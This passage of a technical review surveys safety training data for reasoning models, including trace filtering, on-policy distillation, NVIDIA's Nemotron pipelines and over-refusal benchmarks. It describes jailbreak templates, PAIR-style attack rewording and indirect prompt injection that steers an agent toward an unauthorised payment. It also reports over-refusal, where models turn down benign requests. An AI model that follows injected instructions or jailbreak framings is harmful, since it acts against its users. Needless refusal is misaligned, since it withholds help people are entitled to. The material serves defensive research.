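- It rejects the harmful request but considers going along with the framing, such as a persona that the jailbreak asks for ("weak vacillation").
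- It adds harmful details while explaining the danger.
- It reaches one conclusion, and the answer does the opposite.

Filtering reduced most of these faults, but the share of traces with weak vacillation doubled, from 33% to 66%, because such traces contain nothing harmful and the guard passes them while removing others. To test whether they mattered, the researchers trained R1-7B on sets of 250 examples. Removing traces with any of the other faults brought no improvement, but also removing those with weak vacillation cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. Apparently, a model trained on traces that consider going along with a jailbreak sometimes does so.

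Only 6.6% of the original responses had none of the five faults, so filtering them all out would waste most of the teacher's work. It was cheaper to change the teacher's instructions. One version told R1 to look for risks while thinking. A stricter version also told it to refuse at once, without considering other ways to fulfil a harmful request. The researchers also tried short traces from GPT-4o, traces that check a fixed list of harm categories, and refusals with an empty trace. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

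| Training data | ASR | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| R1, default instructions | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| R1, told to look for risks | 11.5% | 5.5% | 65.1% |
| R1, stricter instructions | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o, short traces | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o, checklist traces | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| Fixed refusal, empty trace | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

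The instructions made a bigger difference than the choice of teacher. For R1-7B, replacing the default instructions with stricter ones lowered the ASR from 38% to 6.7% with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, and from 30% to 14.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack tests used only 50 harmful questions, so small differences in the table mean little. The over-refusal figures are probably too low, because the 100 benign training prompts came from XSTest, as did the test prompts.

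The safety traces for the Olmo 3 Think models also came from R1, so this suggests that a guard alone might not have helped them much and that better instructions for R1 might have helped more.

### What a safety trace needs to contain

The short and checklist traces worked well enough that long deliberation seems to add little. AltTrain's traces are shorter still. For a harmful prompt, In and colleagues took the first sentence of R1's trace, which restates the request, then added a sentence from GPT-4o on whether and why the request is harmful, and a fixed sentence saying that no further thought is needed. For a benign prompt, they followed the assessment with the rest of R1's trace and R1's answer. The prompts came from SafeChain, so they had passed the same all-five filter.

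Their results for R1-7B, averaged over six tests of harmful requests and four of reasoning, were:

| Training data | Examples | Complied with harmful requests | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.2% | 0% | 72.6% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 6.8% | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 70.3% | 0.8% | 62.0% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 21.3% | 30.0% | 71.2% |
| AltTrain | 1,000 | 14.3% | 31.6% | 69.5% |
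| AltTrain | 3,000 | 10.4% | 2.4% | 70.5% |

AltTrain did much better with prompts from the same pool, so SafeChain's main weakness was probably its traces rather than the selection effect. Restoring the hard prompts might still help against harder attacks, but this comparison can't show whether it would.

Removing the sentence that assesses harm raised R1-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 14.3% to 31.5%, and R1-8B's from 4.8% to 15.6%. The researchers included the opening sentence to protect reasoning, but the evidence for its effect is weaker, since removing it lowered the reasoning score only for R1-8B.

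Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, found a similar pattern in traces that models wrote unprompted. Questions about whether a request is acceptable were common before safe answers and nearly absent before unsafe ones. Inserting such questions while R1-7B was thinking raised its share of safe responses on one test from 53% to 90%, compared with 74% after training on SafeChain. This kind of doubt differs from the vacillation found to be harmful, which is about whether to play along with a jailbreak's persona.

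### A strong teacher or the model's own responses

A teacher's responses can also be unlike anything the student would write, and some researchers blame this gap for the safety tax. The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $p$ be the student's distribution over responses to a prompt, and let $Z$ be the share of them that the guard accepts. Let $q^*$ be the distribution of the student's accepted responses, so that $q^*(y) = p(y)/Z$. For any source $q$ of accepted responses,

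$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log Z + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term is the same for every source. The second is zero only if $q$ equals $q^*$, so the student's own accepted responses require the smallest change. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use this result in *ThinkSafe* to argue for on-policy data. However, the result applies only to safety prompts and doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its maths ability.

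On-policy data is also scarce for the prompts where a developer needs it most, those the student usually answers unsafely. A student that answers a prompt safely 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average to produce one usable response. Lee and colleagues therefore add an instruction that steers the student toward refusing, filter the responses with a guard, and fine-tune the student on what remains. They report large safety gains with competitive reasoning scores. A guard would still miss weak vacillation in the student's traces, as it did in R1's.

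Xie and colleagues had the student model, s1.1-7B, rewrite each of the teacher's reasoning traces and answers in its own words. They kept the original whenever the rewrite rambled or commented on the task. The model's reasoning score before safety training was 57.8%.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, reworded | Safety, original | Safety, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
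| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The researchers attribute the recovery to a smaller gap between the data and the student, but greater variety in the traces may explain much of it. DirectRefusal repeats one trace, and the traces in R1-ACT, an earlier dataset from In and colleagues' group, follow a fixed three-step form. Rewording breaks up that repetition. STAR-1's traces were already varied, and rewording them gained only 3.4 points.

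Training settings also matter. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's reasoning score by 17 points in this experiment, but lowered R1-7B's by only 3 in Wang, Tu and colleagues' own tests. They used a fifth of the learning rate, which could explain much of the difference, although the models and reasoning tests also differed.

A more direct comparison comes from Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. In their method, the student writes responses during training, and a frozen copy of the original model, with a safety instruction $s$ in view, supplies the target probabilities for each token. Related methods such as *PolicyAlign* (2026), which puts a written policy in the copy's instructions, minimise

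$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s, x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

This resembles deliberative alignment without a stored set of responses, so there are no finished answers for a guard to filter.

Matched data gave Erichson and Dong a better balance of safety and reasoning than data from an outside teacher. It also did better than responses the student had written before training began, which count as on-policy data in the broader sense. The gains were largest for small models, at 8.9 points for the R1 1.5B model and 5.5 for Qwen3-0.6B.

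The method has its own problems. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that a copy given safety principles drifts into short, cautious responses, which the student learns to imitate. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the copy's guidance breaks down late in a response if the student started badly, and that much of the training signal concerns style rather than safety.

An outside teacher can still be useful if the student generates the training responses. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a small model with safety built into its pretraining taught another model of the same size. The student became safer when the teacher corrected the student's own responses than when the student copied the teacher's. The correction method requires the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

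The results from Zhang and colleagues are encouraging for developers who can get only finished text from a teacher. With good instructions and a low learning rate, an outside teacher's traces cut the average ASR from 59% to 6% and lowered reasoning performance by about 2 points. Developers can also mix the two sources. In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write the safety reasoning for harmful prompts but took the answers to benign prompts from the model they were training.

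## 2025–2026: NVIDIA's Nemotron pipeline, step by step

The chipmaker NVIDIA also trains open-weight language models, called Nemotron, and publishes technical reports and much of the training data. These show how the company built a filtered pipeline and what it changed between 2025 and mid-2026.

An invented prompt helps to compare the versions. In one message, a tenant asks which cleaning products would make a flatmate ill and how to leave a shared lease early. Only the first request is harmful. Refusing the whole message would be safe but would leave the tenant without help on the lease.

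### The Llama-Nemotron data and the safety recipe

*Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets* describes the roughly 30 million synthetic examples used to train three NVIDIA reasoning models from 2025. Nearly 20 million are maths problems, and only 31,426, about 0.1%, concern safety. A separate table of responses by model lists exactly 31,426 for Mixtral-8x22B, an open chat model from Mistral, so Mixtral probably wrote all the safety responses and no others. The counts may be simplified, though, because they also list a single Qwen model for every maths example, while the text names several models for maths.

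If Mixtral wrote the safety responses, they had no long reasoning traces. NVIDIA explains how it filtered the chat, maths and code responses, for example by using a reward model to choose among several chat responses. It doesn't explain how it filtered the safety responses, so it is unclear whether Mixtral had special instructions for a prompt like the tenant's.

In the same year, NVIDIA published a safety recipe for companies that want to fine-tune an open model before using it in agents (systems that act through software tools). The recipe uses on-policy data, so the tenant would get a reply in the model's own style, and the quality of the reply would depend on how well the model already handles such messages.

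NVIDIA tested one open model before and after this training:

| Score | Before | After | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 88% | 94% | Safety of responses to two sets of test prompts, as judged by guard models |
| Product security | 56% | 63% | Share of attack probes on which the model does better than average |

The content-safety prompts came from the test sets of Nemotron Content Safety v2 and WildGuardMix. For each dataset, a guard model trained on that dataset judged the responses. If the score is the share of responses judged safe, the unsafe share fell from 12% to 6%.

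The security score comes from garak, a program that probes a model with many kinds of automated attack. A score of 63% means that the model did better than average on 63% of the probes, not that it resisted 63% of the attacks. The average is presumably that of a group of reference models, so the same model's score could change if garak's developers chose a different group.

NVIDIA found no measurable loss of accuracy on other tasks, but it did not name the model. It also did not compare the model's own responses with an outside teacher's, so it's unclear from the scores how much of the gain came from on-policy data.

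### Where the prompts for Nemotron 3 Nano came from

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a model with 31.6 billion parameters, describes the process in more detail. NVIDIA took harmful prompts from four public collections. By far the largest was Nemotron Content Safety v2, the guard dataset from Ghosh and colleagues, which also supplied safe prompts to balance the harmful ones.

Gretel (2024), a synthetic data company, released 8,361 entries under a licence that allows commercial use. Each has a prompt, a response and a safe response, along with safety scores, a judge's reasoning and an estimated probability of harm. NVIDIA used the prompts and generated its own responses, although a developer could train on the safe responses directly.

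Harmful Tasks comes from *Pruning for Protection* (2024), a study of whether removing some of a model's weights makes it harder to jailbreak. The researchers wrote 225 tasks, 45 in each of five categories:

- misinformation
- security threats and cybercrime
- hate speech and discrimination
- substance abuse and dangerous practices
- unlawful behaviour

They graded the tasks as low, medium or high in severity and kept them hypothetical. They then put every task into each of ten jailbreak templates, which gave 2,250 prompts. Four templates assign the model a role, three distract it with another task, and three pretend that the user has special privileges.

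If a developer used all 2,250 prompts, the model would see each template 225 times, always with a refusal. It could then learn to refuse prompts just because they are in jailbreak form, as in the WildJailbreak experiments. The safety section of *Nemotron 3 Nano* doesn't mention using harmless prompts in jailbreak form to prevent this.

Red-Team-2K is a set of 2,000 prompts in 16 categories from *JailBreakV* (2024), which introduced a jailbreak test for models that accept images. The researchers selected prompts by hand from AdvBench, HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and other sources, and used a GPT model to rewrite badly worded BeaverTails questions. They based the categories on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta's Llama 2, then added types of harm that appeared only in the older datasets. They labelled the AdvBench and HH-RLHF prompts themselves because those datasets had no category labels.

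NVIDIA lists both Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K as sources of common jailbreak techniques, but only Harmful Tasks fits that description. Red-Team-2K consists of plain requests that *JailBreakV* turned into jailbreaks. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), which uses Red-Team-2K for testing, describes the dataset's prompts as explicitly harmful. Most of the jailbreak wording in Nano's data must therefore have come from the ten Harmful Tasks templates, unless NVIDIA added others.

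The collections also overlap, because both Nemotron Content Safety v2 and Red-Team-2K draw on prompts from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Some prompts in a dataset from December 2025 may therefore be four years old and appear more than once.

### How Nano's responses were written and filtered

To get safe responses, NVIDIA put each harmful prompt inside a "safe prompt wrapper", a template that steers the teacher toward a suitable refusal, and then filtered the responses with a guard. The wrapper is much like the safety context distillation that Meta used for Llama 2.

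*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes several refusal strategies, and the templates for self-harm prompts encourage the teacher to mention suicide prevention helplines. A single fixed refusal would pass the same guard but would be a poor answer to someone in distress.

A wrapper for the tenant's message might instruct the teacher to decline and explain why. The teacher might then give advice about the quarrel without mentioning the lease. The guard would pass both that response and one that also answered the lease question.

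NVIDIA ran a second set of filters on all of Nano's SFT data, including the safety examples. These removed malformed examples and very repetitive reasoning traces. They also removed responses with phrases such as "our values", because some teacher models had produced text promoting a political party or nation. An ordinary refusal can easily contain such a phrase, so this filter may also have removed some good safety examples.

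SFT was only the first use of these prompts. For RLHF, NVIDIA trained a reward model on pairs of responses, in which the rejected one could be either harmful or needlessly cautious:

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe response, produced much as for SFT | Harmful response, obtained with a jailbreak template or found by a guard among ordinary responses |
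| Safe | Response to the prompt as written, if the guard labels it safe | Refusal, produced by a template that tells the model to refuse |

Five open models wrote candidate responses to each prompt, and NVIDIA picked one preferred and one rejected response at random from those that passed the filters.

This neatly gets around the guard's inability to recognise needless refusals, because NVIDIA doesn't need a classifier to find refusals it has asked for. But if a model refuses a safe prompt without being told to, the guard passes that refusal as a preferred response, and the reward model then learns from a pair of refusals. Checking the preferred responses for refusals would prevent this.

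The reward model also scores only the final answer, so it does not penalise the unsafe traces that Jiang and colleagues found behind many safe answers.

### Nemotron 3 Super picks the kind of answer first

For Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from 2026, NVIDIA kept the four collections and added synthetic prompts on subjects that those collections covered poorly. Some of the new prompts look dangerous but should be answered. Others are meant to elicit demographic bias or copyrighted text. NVIDIA also added newer jailbreaks, including indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page. The complete safety set has about 45,000 examples, or about 0.6% of the more than seven million in Super's SFT data.

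Nano's response templates already varied with the type of harm. The main change for Super was that NVIDIA assigned each prompt a response policy before any model wrote an answer. It treated this as a classification problem, with one class for each kind of answer. NVIDIA based the choice on evidence that included the prompt's metadata, its harm category and the predictions of several small classifiers, which checked for signs of self-harm, attacks on a demographic group and hidden instructions.

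NVIDIA names three response policies. The prompts and signals here are illustrations:

| Prompt | Main signal | Response policy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes that they want to hurt themselves | Self-harm risk | Offer support, such as helpline information |
| Someone asks only how to make a flatmate ill | Violence category | Refuse with a brief explanation |
| Someone wants a summary of a letter that contains a hidden order to the assistant | Hidden instruction | Write the summary and ignore the order |

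The third policy would suit the tenant's message because it lets the model answer the harmless part. But the message contains no hidden instruction and falls under violence, so the classifier might assign a refusal instead.

The teacher then writes a short reasoning trace, and only afterwards the answer. If $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the response policy, $z$ the trace, $y$ the answer and $q$ the teacher, the process is roughly

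$$z \sim q(\cdot \mid x, a), \qquad y \sim q(\cdot \mid x, a, z)$$

The trace identifies what may be unsafe about the prompt and what limits the answer should respect. For the tenant, it might describe the first request as one that would injure someone and the second as an ordinary legal question. The answer would then decline the first in a sentence and discuss notice periods and how to find a replacement tenant. NVIDIA asks for answers that follow the policy without mentioning it unnecessarily. Finally, a guard removes any response it labels unsafe.

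NVIDIA took this approach from OpenAI's deliberative alignment. In OpenAI's version, the model works out which rules apply as it writes the trace, whereas NVIDIA chooses the kind of answer beforehand. This should leave less room for the "weak vacillation" that Zhang and colleagues found harmful, in which the model considers complying with a jailbreak in its trace. It also fits In and colleagues' finding that a few sentences of assessment can be enough. But NVIDIA does not compare the new traces with long ones, so this support is indirect.

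Choosing the policy first can introduce new errors, and the guard can catch only some of them. Suppose the classifier picked the wrong policy for 4% of the 45,000 prompts, and half of those 1,800 errors were too strict. The dataset would then have 900 responses that refused more than they should, and a guard that checks only for harm would pass them all. It might also pass a curt refusal to someone who needed a helpline. The guard is most useful when the teacher answered a prompt it should have refused.

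NVIDIA also trained Super to answer without a reasoning trace by removing the traces from a random 3% of the SFT examples, down from 10% for Nano. If the safety data got its proportional share, only about 1,350 safety examples had no trace. The WildJailbreak experiments suggest that this may be enough for plain requests but probably not for jailbreaks.

### Safety tasks in reinforcement learning

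Nano's reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers covered maths, code and tool use but not safety. For Super, NVIDIA added two safety environments (sets of prompts with a way to score responses). One rewards the model for avoiding needless refusals, and the other for resisting jailbreaks.

NVIDIA makes the jailbreak prompts from prompts in the SFT data. An attacking model rewords each one repeatedly, as in the PAIR attack, and tries it on an early version of Super that has had only SFT. NVIDIA keeps the rewordings that often succeed, so the training data contains prompts that are hard for the current model, which a fixed public collection can't provide.

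Hard prompts matter because Super trains with GRPO, which learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all get the same score. Super writes 16 responses to each prompt. If each response is safe with probability $p$, and the score is simply safe or unsafe, the chance that all 16 get the same score is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

If the model answers a prompt safely 98% of the time, the chance that all its sampled responses are safe is 72%, so it usually learns nothing from that prompt. If it answers safely 70% of the time, the chance is only 0.3%. By the end of SFT, most of the old public prompts are probably like the first kind. NVIDIA also drops any prompt that the model already gets right every time.

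In the last stage, RLHF, NVIDIA gives the reward model written principles on sensitive matters such as safety, and can edit them to change which responses score highly.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra translates the data and trains a safety teacher for agents

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the June report on a 550-billion-parameter model, describes no new English safety prompts for SFT. NVIDIA reused Super's 45,000 examples and translated them sentence by sentence into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese.

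To check the translations, NVIDIA translated each one back into English and compared it with the original. It removed those with a similarity score below 0.8, which were 10–15% of the examples in each language, and inspected some of the best and worst by hand. It then sampled about 15,000 examples per language, for a total of about 135,000 including the English originals.

This filter checks translation quality, not safety. Similarity measures can give a high score to two sentences that differ by a single "not", which would matter a lot in advice about cleaning products. A faithful translation can also be a bad answer in another country. If the English response gives an American helpline, a sentence-by-sentence translation will give the same number to someone in Japan. The tenant's lease question has the same problem, since the rules for ending a tenancy differ by country.

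Ultra's reinforcement learning again includes safety. NVIDIA then trains more than ten specialised teacher models and combines their skills in the final model. The agentic safety teacher specialises in resisting indirect prompt injection.

Its training tasks imitate office work. A user makes a harmless request that requires the agent to read a text, such as a patient's notes, a CV or a support ticket. The text contains an attacker's instruction to use a different and more sensitive tool. The four types of attack are unauthorised actions, changes to data, denial of service and theft of data. To make the attacks harder to resist, NVIDIA uses Super to rewrite each hidden instruction until Nano, acting as the defender, follows it. NVIDIA keeps only the attacks that succeed.

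Suppose the tenant asks an agent to summarise some letters about the flat, and one letter contains a hidden order to send the deposit to a stranger's account. The agent needs only its reading tool for the summary. NVIDIA can therefore check the agent's log for a call to the payment tool with the stranger's account number. If $t^*$ is the attacker's target tool, $b^*$ the attacker's chosen inputs to it, and $\tau$ the list of tool calls, the check is

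$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } (t^*, b^*) \in \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The check needs no guard and always gives the same result for the same log. If the agent apologizes and says it won't make the payment but then makes it, the log shows the call, so the outcome isn't counted as safe. This case is the counterpart of the mixed responses that Feng and colleagues found guards prone to miss.

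But the check is also narrow. An agent that did nothing would pass, so the training needs a separate reward for finishing the user's task. An agent that sent half the deposit might also pass, because the inputs would differ from the attacker's. The tasks are also designed so that the attacker never wants the tool the user needs. In real life, someone might ask an agent to pay the rent, and the hidden instruction might change only the account number. The attacks also had to succeed only against Nano, a much smaller model, so many of them may have been easy for Ultra to resist.

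Most harmful requests have no such check. A guard or a person still has to judge, for example, whether a reply about cleaning products would help someone cause an injury, because that depends on what the reply means.

### How the teacher's skill reaches the final model

The final model learns from its specialised teachers by on-policy distillation. As in Erichson and Dong's method, the teacher scores every token that the student writes, but here each kind of task has its own teacher. For a token $y_t$ that follows the text $s_t$, the basic score is

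$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

For example, the student might give a 40% probability to the token that starts the call to the payment tool, while the teacher gives it 1%. If the student picks that token, the score is about −3.7, which lowers its probability. Where the two models agree, the score is zero. The student therefore learns which step was the mistake, while the check on the log gives only one result for the whole task.

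NVIDIA found that this works best when the student can already produce the right behaviour and only needs to choose it more often. The final model closed about 80% of the gap to its teacher on a test of whether it avoids making up facts, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Ignoring a hidden instruction is probably closer to avoiding made-up facts, since it requires a better choice and little new knowledge. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports results for this stage on 11 benchmarks, but none tests prompt injection or harmful requests, so they can't confirm this.

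NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) still lists safety among the aims of SFT for the new Super model, which also accepts images and video. One of that model's specialised teachers is for alignment.

### What NVIDIA publishes and what it leaves out

Developers who want to copy this pipeline can learn where many of the prompts came from and how NVIDIA decided what kind of answer to give, but much less about the filter. The safety sections of the reports on Nano, Super and Ultra do not name the guard that filtered the SFT responses, give the share it rejected, or compare a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. The main results tables for Nano and Super include no safety benchmark.

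The missing rejection rate matters because it would help outsiders estimate how clean the data is. If a guard has harmful recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and it rejects a share $m$ of the responses, then the share $u$ that were unsafe before filtering is

$$u = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

A guard with a recall of 67.4% and a false-positive rate of 2%, about what WildGuard achieved on its own test, would have left some unsafe responses among the 45,000 that Super's dataset kept. If it rejected 5% of the responses, about 4.6% of all responses were unsafe before filtering, and about 700 unsafe ones would remain. If it rejected 2.5%, about 115 would remain, and nobody outside NVIDIA can tell which estimate is closer.

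An experiment without the filter would show whether the guard is worth running at all. If the teacher is careful, the response policies are clear and the traces are short, the guard may have little left to remove. Running it is still an easy precaution, but the experiment would help a developer with limited time decide whether to improve the guard or the teacher's instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions made the largest difference, which suggests improving the instructions.

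NVIDIA has released a safety SFT dataset, Nemotron-SFT-Safety-v2, so other developers can do some of this work themselves. Pongsasit's *nemotron-3-sfted* describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Nano on the English part with its reasoning traces intact. Anyone could also run a new guard over the released responses and have people check the ones it flags, to estimate how many unsafe responses passed the filter. This would not recover the responses that NVIDIA threw away.

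*Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, reuses a public set it calls Nemotron Safety v2, apparently the same data. The developers translated the set into Arabic, kept two thirds of it in Arabic and one third in English, and removed the 3.4% of rows that failed their translation checks. They then added harmful prompts written by native speakers, for a total of 47,500 rows. Because these rows are short compared with the rest of the training data, they made up only 0.07% of the tokens sampled in SFT.

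The Jais team did not expect translated data to be enough, so it built another 15,600 examples on religious and regional subjects, using variants of prompts the model had failed, along with harmless prompts for comparison. NVIDIA, by contrast, translated the same English prompts into every language for Ultra.

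## 2025–2026: Needless refusals and how training data causes or cures them

A guard that checks only for harm lets needless refusals into the training data. Safety data can also teach a model to refuse too much in other ways. Researchers have tested several of the causes separately and tried to remove them by changing the data, the prompts or the reward.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

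Röttger and colleagues had suspected that models react to alarming words such as "kill". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary words can have the same effect. A request for help making a video of fake customer testimonials also contains ordinary phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". If the training data contains only refusals to such requests, the model can learn to refuse in response to those phrases too.

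To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model without safety training on refusals and ordinary answers, with the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{answer}}$$

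Before training, the model refused 4% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone ($\alpha = 1$), it refused all of them. With most of the weight on ordinary answers ($\alpha = 0.2$), it still refused 71%, but only 45% when GPT-4o had reworded the requests to drop more of the original detail. The model was more likely to refuse a harmless request if it was closer to a harmful one in the training data.

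The wording of the refusals matters as well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples and split each response into a stock refusal sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons for refusing. They made several versions of the data and fine-tuned base models on each, together with 1,024 general instructions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

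| What the safety responses contain | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 2% | 4% | 60% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% |

Leaving out the stock sentence nearly doubled the share of safe prompts that the model answered, but the model also answered a few more requests that were plainly harmful. On four harder safety tests, the model trained on reasons alone had an average failure rate of 20%, compared with 21% for the model trained on both the reasons and the stock sentence.

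A likely explanation is that training most strongly affects the first tokens of a refusal. If every safety response opens with the same apology, the model can refuse without using the details of the request. It has to use those details to predict an opening specific to the request, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal."

### How the teacher and the guard tilt the data

Many needless refusals in safety data come from the teacher model that wrote the responses. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 prompts that look harmful but have a safe answer. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 88%. The prompts were unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had refused. But developers can't avoid the problem by choosing easier prompts, because they use borderline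 ones like these to teach a model which requests to refuse.

The guard then makes the balance worse. Suppose a teacher writes 100 answers to borderline but acceptable prompts, and 50 refuse while 50 help. The guard passes all 50 refusals. If it wrongly rejects 10 of the helpful answers, 90 answers remain, and the share of refusals has risen from 50% to 56%. In general, if the share of refusals is $\rho$ and the guard's false-positive rate on helpful answers is $f$, the share after filtering is

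$$\rho' = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)(1-f)}$$

In the example, $f$ is 20%, far above the few percent that guards show on ordinary test sets, but guards do much worse on borderline material. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 300 prompts from an over-refusal benchmark. The smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 75% of the prompts the experts considered safe. Guards probably make fewer such mistakes when they judge responses, but if this one flagged helpful answers at the same rate, the share of refusals in the example would reach 80%. A second guard would tilt the data further toward refusals, since it could reject more of the helpful answers but none of the refusals.

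Labeling the prompts as acceptable beforehand and discarding every refusal would leave 40 helpful answers. It would also remove any subject the teacher always refuses, and those are the subjects on which the new model most needs examples. Changing the teacher's instructions may work better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing helpful answers to their training prompts, even though it fully answered fewer than half of their test prompts without special instructions.

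### Benign prompts that are too few or too easy

Ordinary instructions do little to correct a model that refuses borderline requests, because they look nothing like those requests. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca with just 248 prompts made from their cleaned-up harmful requests. The refusal column averages five sets of benign prompts, and the attack column averages three sets of harmful ones:

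| Benign data used with the refusals | Benign prompts refused | School maths problems refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training at all | 7% | 0% | 83% |
| About 22,000 Alpaca instructions | 90% | 96% | 0.5% |
| 248 matched prompts | 29% | 1% | 4% |

The matched prompts cut needless refusals by two thirds but slightly raised the attack success rate. The gap is probably unusually large. A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is badly broken, and the models in the WildJailbreak experiments, which were trained on far more general data, rarely refused XSTest's safe prompts even without lookalikes. The refusals may have had too much weight in this experiment.

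Lookalikes can also be too easy, and a model learns little about when to stop refusing from a prompt it would have answered anyway. In the comparison by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the same models refused an average of 12% of XSTest's prompts and 40% of FalseReject's.

### OR-Bench, a larger and harder test

XSTest was too small to show which subjects cause needless refusals, and by 2024 Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe prompts. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such prompts. The open model Mixtral wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one into five milder versions. Three large models then voted on whether each version was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, along with a hard set of a little over 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. *OR-Bench* also includes 600 harmful prompts to expose models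 that answer everything.

Across the 32 models tested, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard safe ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. Between early 2023 and early 2024, GPT-3.5's refusals of the hard safe prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Adding a safety instruction made all four models tested refuse more of both kinds of prompt, but by different amounts. GPT-3.5 refused about 35 points more of the harmful prompts and 55 points more of the safe ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20 points more of the harmful prompts and only 10 points more of the safe ones.

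The trade-off did not always hold, however. The GPT-4 models refused only 7% to 13% of the hard safe prompts and were much safer than the last GPT-3.5 model.

The hard set has a serious flaw, because many of its prompts appear to be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the prompts that passed their filter were harmful. Zhou and colleagues had experts label 300 prompts, including 150 from the hard set, and the published error rates imply that about 56 of the 150, or 37%, were harmful. Both estimates could be right. If a few hundred harmful prompts slipped into the 80,000, models would refuse most of them, which would concentrate them in the hard set because it consists of prompts that models refuse.

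Zhou and colleagues blame a step in the filter. When the three models voted against a prompt, a weaker model answered it, and the prompt could still get in if that answer looked safe. But a harmful question can easily get a vague, harmless answer. A model with good judgement should therefore refuse much of the hard set, and using the set as benign training data would teach a model to comply with some harmful requests.

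### FalseReject, training data for borderline requests

OR-Bench has prompts but no answers. FalseReject, from Ohio State University and Amazon, adds about 15,000 training examples in 44 categories. To get varied prompts, the researchers extracted people, places and objects from existing harmful prompts and had one model build new requests around them. A second model judged whether each request was unsafe, and the first used that feedback to make its next attempt look more dangerous while staying harmless. People checked the separate test set.

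Each training response points out that the request has a safe and an unsafe reading, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the other, and ends with a word of caution. The researchers also made a version with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

They fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. For Llama 3 8B, the shares of acceptable responses were:

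| Training data | Harmful prompts (StrongReject) | OR-Bench hard set | FalseReject test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of Tülu 3 data | 99.4% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| The same, plus FalseReject | 99.7% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| General reasoning data | 38.3% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| The same, plus FalseReject with traces | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FalseReject improved each model where it was weak. The model trained on Tülu 3 data needed to refuse less, because that data already contains refusals. The reasoning model had learned to answer nearly everything, and training on 1,300 examples made it safe, even though their prompts were all meant to be harmless. It presumably learned from the parts of the responses that avoid helping with the unsafe reading of a prompt. Scores on general knowledge and school maths barely changed.

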